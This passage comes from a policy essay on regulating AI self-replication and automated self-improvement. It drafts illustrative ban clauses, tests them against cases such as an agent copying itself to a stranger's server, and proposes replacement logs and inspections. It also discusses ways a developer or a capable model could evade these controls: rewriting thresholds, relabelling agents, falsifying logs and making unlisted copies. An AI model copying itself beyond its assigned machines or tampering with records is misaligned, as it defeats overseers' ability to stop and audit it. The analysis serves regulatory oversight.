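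The series is also less smooth than the objection implies, because the five answers change independently. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its copies far more freedom than PBT does but goes back to choosing parents by a fixed rule. EvoTrainer lets a model redesign the training but still requires a signature. A legislator can therefore regulate particular answers instead of having to pick a point on a single scale from harmless to dangerous.

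A ban could start at the third step, where a model's output first determines what the outer loop copies. An inspector could check this fairly easily by reading the code, but the ban would prohibit a puzzle run in which a language model picks donors among eight known machines. It would be better to start the ban where an improved model begins to help run the loop, because the acceleration can begin there. This is harder to check, since an inspector has to know what a company does with a model after training. For the third step, a duty to keep records would be enough.

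A company could evade either boundary by keeping a fixed copying rule, like the one in the eight-member run, and having its newest language model rewrite the thresholds every morning. The program that makes the copies would still contain only a few comparisons and a random draw, so an inspector would also have to ask who wrote the rule and when it last changed.

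## Writing a rule and keeping records that separate the cases

Much of the difficulty in applying the proposed bans comes from undefined words such as "itself" and "improve". A legislator could avoid those words and write conditions that an inspector can check. The clause below turns the five questions about a run into such conditions. It is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it as law.

> Illustrative clause, first version
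>
> Nobody may operate an AI system if (a) the copied system's own output causes the copying, or (b) a copy goes to a computer that the operator did not assign to the run.
>
> Nobody may operate an AI system if at least two of these conditions hold: (c) a copy can act outside the run; (d) the number of copies has no set limit; and (e) the system sets its own selection criterion or range of changes.

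Conditions (a) and (b) are each enough because they seem closest to the danger. A model that directs its own copying can carry on after people want it to stop, and a copy on an unassigned computer can survive a shutdown. The other three conditions also describe plenty of harmless software. For example, a customer-service chatbot acts outside any training run, and some spam filters adjust their own thresholds. The rule needs no separate condition for what a copy contains, because weights can't act outside the run without software to run them.

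### Seven cases

The table applies the first version to six systems and, as a check, to the kind of replication the bans are meant to prevent.

| Case | (a) Own output | (b) Unassigned computer | (c) Acts outside | (d) No limit | (e) Sets criterion or range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PBT | No | No | No | No | No | Allowed |
| Eight-member run | No | No | No | No | No | Allowed |
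| The same run, with a language model choosing donors | No | No | No | No | No | Allowed, but for a poor reason |
| Agent with an archive of descendants | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Banned: too much |
| Automatic scaling of a deployed model | No | No | Yes | Often yes | No | Banned: too much |
| Replication test in a sealed environment | Yes | No | No | No | No | Banned: too much |
| Agent that copies itself to a stranger's server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Banned, as intended |

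Automatic scaling fails, although nobody intends to ban it, because a public chatbot acts outside the run and its operator might not limit the number of copies. The sealed test fails on condition (a) alone, so the clause would prohibit the experiments that show regulators whether models can replicate. The clause would also ban the archive agent outright, even though a fixed rule picks the parents and the researchers keep every descendant in a closed environment.

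Condition (b) has a worse fault, which the table doesn't show. It would ban companies from openly publishing a model's weights, because strangers could then download them to computers that the company never assigned. The ban would cover the Qwen models that the eight-member run depends on. Legislators may want rules on publishing weights, but they shouldn't introduce them by accident in a clause about replication.

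The clause also covers too little. The language model that chooses donors falls outside condition (a) because it isn't one of the models being copied. Two agents could exploit the same gap by copying each other, since neither one's output would cause its own copying. The word "causes" is unclear too, because every answer a member gives affects its score and so influences the copying to some degree.

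### The revised clause

> Illustrative clause, revised version
>
> 1. An operator must not let an AI model's output start a copy of any model on a computer that the operator has not listed for the run.
>
> 2. If an AI model's output can start copies that have access to anything outside the run, the operator must limit their number by means that no model can change.
>
> 3. An operator needs written approval before a run in which an AI model's output chooses which models to copy, or sets the selection score, the copying rule or the range of changes. The approval must name the model or agent that does this, and it covers improved successors only if it expressly includes them.
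>
> 4. Paragraphs 1 to 3 do not apply to output that affects copying only through scores, under a rule that people wrote and fixed before the run.

An unlisted computer now matters only if a model's output starts the copy there. Acting outside the run matters only if a model also directs the copying and a limit is missing. A system that controls the score or the range of changes needs approval but is not banned for that alone, because the danger depends on what else the system can do.

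| Case | Result under the revised version | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PBT and the eight-member run | Allowed | The networks affect copying only through scores |
| The same run, with a language model choosing donors | Needs approval | A model chooses what to copy |
| Agent with an archive of descendants | Needs approval that expressly covers successors | Improved agents write the next versions |
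| Automatic scaling | Allowed | An ordinary program starts copies when demand rises |
| Sealed replication test | Needs approval | A model starts copies, but only on listed machines |
| Agent that copies itself to a stranger's server | Banned | The computer is not on the list |

The sentence about successors is meant to address recursive self-improvement. A company may use last year's model to run a population if the approval names that model. Before the resulting model runs the next population, a person must approve that step, unless a person openly accepted the whole chain at the start.

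The rule still gives some awkward results. The experiment in which Air and colleagues let a model spread over four rented machines would satisfy paragraph 1 if they had listed all four. It would satisfy paragraph 2 only with an enforced limit, such as a firewall that blocked every other address, because stopping the chain by hand depends on somebody paying attention. A small group that lets a language model choose among eight known machines has to do paperwork even though there is very little danger. On the other hand, a company could still select chatbots by how many users renew their subscriptions, since paragraph 4 exempts anything that works through a score. A rule about replication is probably the wrong place to deal with that.

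### A log entry for every replacement

Paragraph 4 depends on whether copying followed a rule that people had fixed. An inspector who arrives after the run can confirm this only from records. For each replacement, she needs a record of the donor, the recipient, their scores, the time, the changed settings and the authority for the run.

The published method already stores most of this. Xu and colleagues report that after each test on the puzzles used for copying decisions, a member's process writes the member's weights, the training program's notes, the hyperparameters, the score and the running time to shared storage. Each record has a publication time and stays there until the run ends. The researchers traced the ancestry of their best checkpoint back through the replacements, so they must also have kept some link between donors and recipients.

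The following entry is invented, but it follows their rule.

| Field | Sample entry | In the published record? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Member 6 | Yes |
| Donor | Member 2, stored record from 26 h 40 min | The record is; the description doesn't mention a separate entry for the link |
| Current scores of members 1 to 8, percent | 76.2, 75.1, 77.1, 74.7, 75.8, 71.6, 74.2, 73.8 | Yes |
| Donor's score | 77.3 percent | Yes |
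| Time | 31 h 12 min of running time; 07:40 on day two | Yes |
| Reason | Gap of 5.5 points, above the threshold of 3.9 | An inspector can recalculate it |
| Random draw | Sixth of seven possible donors | Not mentioned |
| Changed settings | Learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001; attempts per puzzle from 8 to 6 | Yes, by comparing successive records |
| Authority | Approval 1, signed before launch, for eight listed machines and at most eight running members | Not mentioned |
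| Rule | Version and fingerprint of the file with the copying rule | Not mentioned |

The inspector can check the decision with simple arithmetic. Member 3 has the best current score, 77.1 percent, and member 6 is 5.5 points behind. The threshold is the larger of the standard deviation of the eight scores (1.6 points) and 5 percent of the best score (3.9 points), so it is 3.9 points. Member 6 is one of the two lowest members and its gap exceeds the threshold, so the rule requires a replacement. The seven possible donors are the three current leaders and, in this example, four old records that match or beat the best score.

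Next she checks the settings. Member 6 takes the donor's learning rate of 0.00008, and a random factor of 1.25 raises it to 0.0001. For attempts per puzzle, the process starts from member 6's own value of eight, divides it by 1.3 and rounds the result to six. Both new values are within the approved ranges. A real entry would be longer, because 55 settings could change in the eight-member run, 35 of them controlling how often members practise each type of puzzle. Each setting has a 20 percent chance of being altered, so the process would alter about 11 per replacement, in addition to copying values from the donor.

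The "reason" field matters most when a crash forces a replacement. Without a crash report in the log, the copy looks like a breach or a manual intervention.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If every entry includes the rule's fingerprint, an inspector can see whether the thresholds changed partway through. The fingerprint doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote each version, so the inspector still has to ask.

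### What the log cannot prove

A correct log shows that the recorded copies followed the rule, but not that they were the only copies made. Anyone with access to the shared folder can duplicate a checkpoint with one ordinary command, and the outer loop wouldn't record it. The log also doesn't cover what the finished model can do, which has to be tested separately.

The operator could also falsify the log. If each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, later changes can be detected, but an entry that was false from the start looks the same as a true one. An intruder, or a capable model that gained access to the folder, could do similar damage. Even well-funded companies have security weaknesses. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed its next model. Many of these may have been minor, but the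 run should still send each entry immediately to a separate store that allows additions but not deletions.

Treaty proposals go further. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), from the companion website of a book that warns against superintelligence, would create an international agency to monitor clusters of AI chips. Its inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun an operator's declared work at their own facility. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a form of rerunning that needs less computation, in which inspectors repeat only a small part of the work and infer that the rest is probably correct.

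Inspectors could check the eight-member run by repeating a round of training from one saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The run has roughly 2,600 twelve-minute intervals between checkpoints. If the operator had falsified 26 of them, checking 100 at random would find at least one with a probability of about 64 percent and take about 80 processor-hours. Checking 300 would raise the probability to about 96 percent and take 240 processor-hours, or 11 percent of the original run. Sampling offers little protection against a single false interval, which 100 checks would find less than 4 percent of the time.

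The rerun also wouldn't match the original run exactly. In the method of Xu and colleagues, members collect attempts at puzzles until they have enough and then cancel the unfinished ones, so small differences in timing change the training material. The operator would have to save the attempts each round used. Inspectors could then repeat the weight corrections, allowing for small rounding differences, and check separately whether the saved attempts plausibly came from that model.

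In his talk, Scher also suggests restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users' requests but can't easily work together on one large training run. This would hardly detect population-based training. Ordinary training across several groups needs an exchange after every step, but the eight-member run copied weights about once every 48 minutes on average, and each copy involved only a small set of additional weights. Inspectors who relied on slow connections could mistake a population for eight unrelated small runs, so they would need the log to add up the population's computing power.

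Keep the Future Human, a set of proposals for limiting AI, describes "attested training", in which the training procedure produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used to make a model. This proof would resolve many doubts about falsified entries, but it would not show what happened to the weights afterwards, so inspectors would still have to look for unlisted copies.

### Misleading labels and routine approvals

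A developer could call an autonomous research agent "population-based training" and claim the exemption in paragraph 4, but the exemption doesn't depend on the name. The developer would have to produce a rule, and the inspector would apply it to the stored scores and random draws. If an agent had chosen the donors by its own judgement, a rule made of a few thresholds would be very unlikely to reproduce all 82 decisions.

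A developer could have its agent write the thresholds that an ordinary program then applies, and recalculation would not expose this. To detect it, the inspector needs the history of the rule file and the records of the agent's work, and may also need employees who are willing to talk. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes protection for whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year unless the agency's council changed the limit. A developer could delete many files in a day, which is another reason to keep the log elsewhere.

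Approval can also become a formality. The draft treaty requires the operator to send the agency a report, including all the training code, before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The agency would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the operator would report them as they happened. This suits a population run well because the permitted ranges can serve as the approved changes and the log as the report. However, if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the period, but an overworked office could still approve many runs by failing to reply.

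Approvals are more useful if they contain limits that a run can break. An inspector can check very little against an approval for "population-based training of a language model". The approval should instead specify eight machines, at most eight running members, a range for every setting and a person with the power to stop the run. The outer loop can then halt automatically when it reaches a limit. Keep the Future Human also describes licences that permit a fixed amount of training before the operator needs new permission. With 12-hour licences, a 66-hour run would need six permissions, far fewer than 82 signatures but enough for someone to look at the results during the run.

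Outside auditors would help only if they could see enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the tests and audits Amodei proposes would have "teeth". He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He also says that evaluators working inside the companies have received less than the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A replacement log avoids some of that conflict, since an auditor can recalculate every decision without removing weights from the company. She would still need supervised access to the weights to check that the log describes the real models.

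### Whether exceptions weaken a ban

Some supporters of a broad ban would reject the exemption for population-based training however well it was worded. They argue that automated improvement speeds up AI development whether a language model or a simple rule is in charge, and that companies could exploit any exception. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts made a related complaint about Amodei's outline for legislation as a whole, saying it would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Casar renewed his call to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

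Scher argues for drawing the line widely because AI progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if a treaty limits only one, the other continues. He also wants to stop early because nobody knows how close the dangerous point is, which he compares to driving towards a cliff in fog. Population-based training is a better method in this sense. Starting from poor settings, it succeeded where separate runs on the same equipment failed, and it saved people some of the work of tuning.

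This argument has some merit, and an exemption does have a drawback. But a ban on everything that adds speed would also have to cover ordinary searches for good settings, and then most machine-learning research. The draft treaty would restrict much of this research. It covers work that improves the methods behind frontier models, and it defines those methods broadly enough to include new ways of training. It also restricts research on "decentralized training methods", and Xu and colleagues call their system decentralised. The treaty's term probably refers to training spread across separate sites, but the shared word could cause trouble for them.

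Yet the same treaty would allow small runs. It defines a training run to include large hyperparameter searches that update weights, so it would apparently count a whole population as one run. By the earlier estimate, the eight-member run used 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the reporting threshold but would have crossed it if the processors had worked about a third faster than assumed. The experiment with simulated e-mail and calendar tasks took 2,880 processor-hours, or about 1.04 × 10²² operations, and would need a report. The treaty would ban further training of an existing model only from 10²³ operations. Inspectors would still monitor the machines, because 32 recent processors far exceed the limit for unmonitored clusters, which is equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

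Rules can therefore set strict limits on size and still exempt fixed-rule copying. The exemption should apply only to the clause on replication and self-direction, and a population run should remain subject to every limit on computing power and every test of the finished model. That removes the main incentive to relabel a large project as fixed-rule copying. It won't satisfy people who also want to stop improvements in methods, and they are right that a replacement log does nothing to slow those. But Scher calls verification of a research ban one of the weak points of his plan, so the broader ban could also be evaded.

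### Prison terms and unclear words

Opponents of the Sanders and Casar bill have nearly the opposite worry. Schlangen's article in Reason objects to its undefined terms and to its criminal penalties for violations that are merely reckless. The summary by Sanders and Casar says the penalties also cover attempts to "circumvent" the prohibitions, and compares the maximum of 20 years in prison with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A provision on circumvention helps against relabelled agents, but it could also worry a researcher who changes an experiment on a lawyer's advice to keep it legal.

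Such a researcher can be affected without being prosecuted. A university group may drop a population experiment if nobody can tell it whether the outer loop is an AI system. The revised clause reduces this problem by referring to listed machines, fixed rules and limits, but some uncertainty remains because "access to anything outside the run" could be read to include a connection that downloads routine software updates.

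It would help to let developers get a binding answer about what the clause covers before they start. The draft treaty has a division of its agency answer researchers' questions about what its research restrictions cover, and a national regulator could do the same for this clause. It would also help to scale the penalties, with a correction order or a fine for a missing log entry, and prison only for someone who knowingly lets a model start copies on unlisted computers or falsifies records to hide them. A regulator could also suspend a company's permission to train, which costs a large developer more than most fines. That would address the objection, which supporters of a ban may raise, that a rich company would treat fines as a business expense.

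The two sides might agree on record-keeping first. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" measures that prepare governments to slow automated AI research and do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. They don't discuss replacement logs, but these fit the description because the eight-member run already stored most of the necessary data. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request estimates of work completed without human review. With a log, evaluators could check those estimates against individual decisions. A small laboratory could add the missing fields with a short program, but the separate store and the saved attempts would cost more, so a regulator could require those two only for runs above a set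 size.
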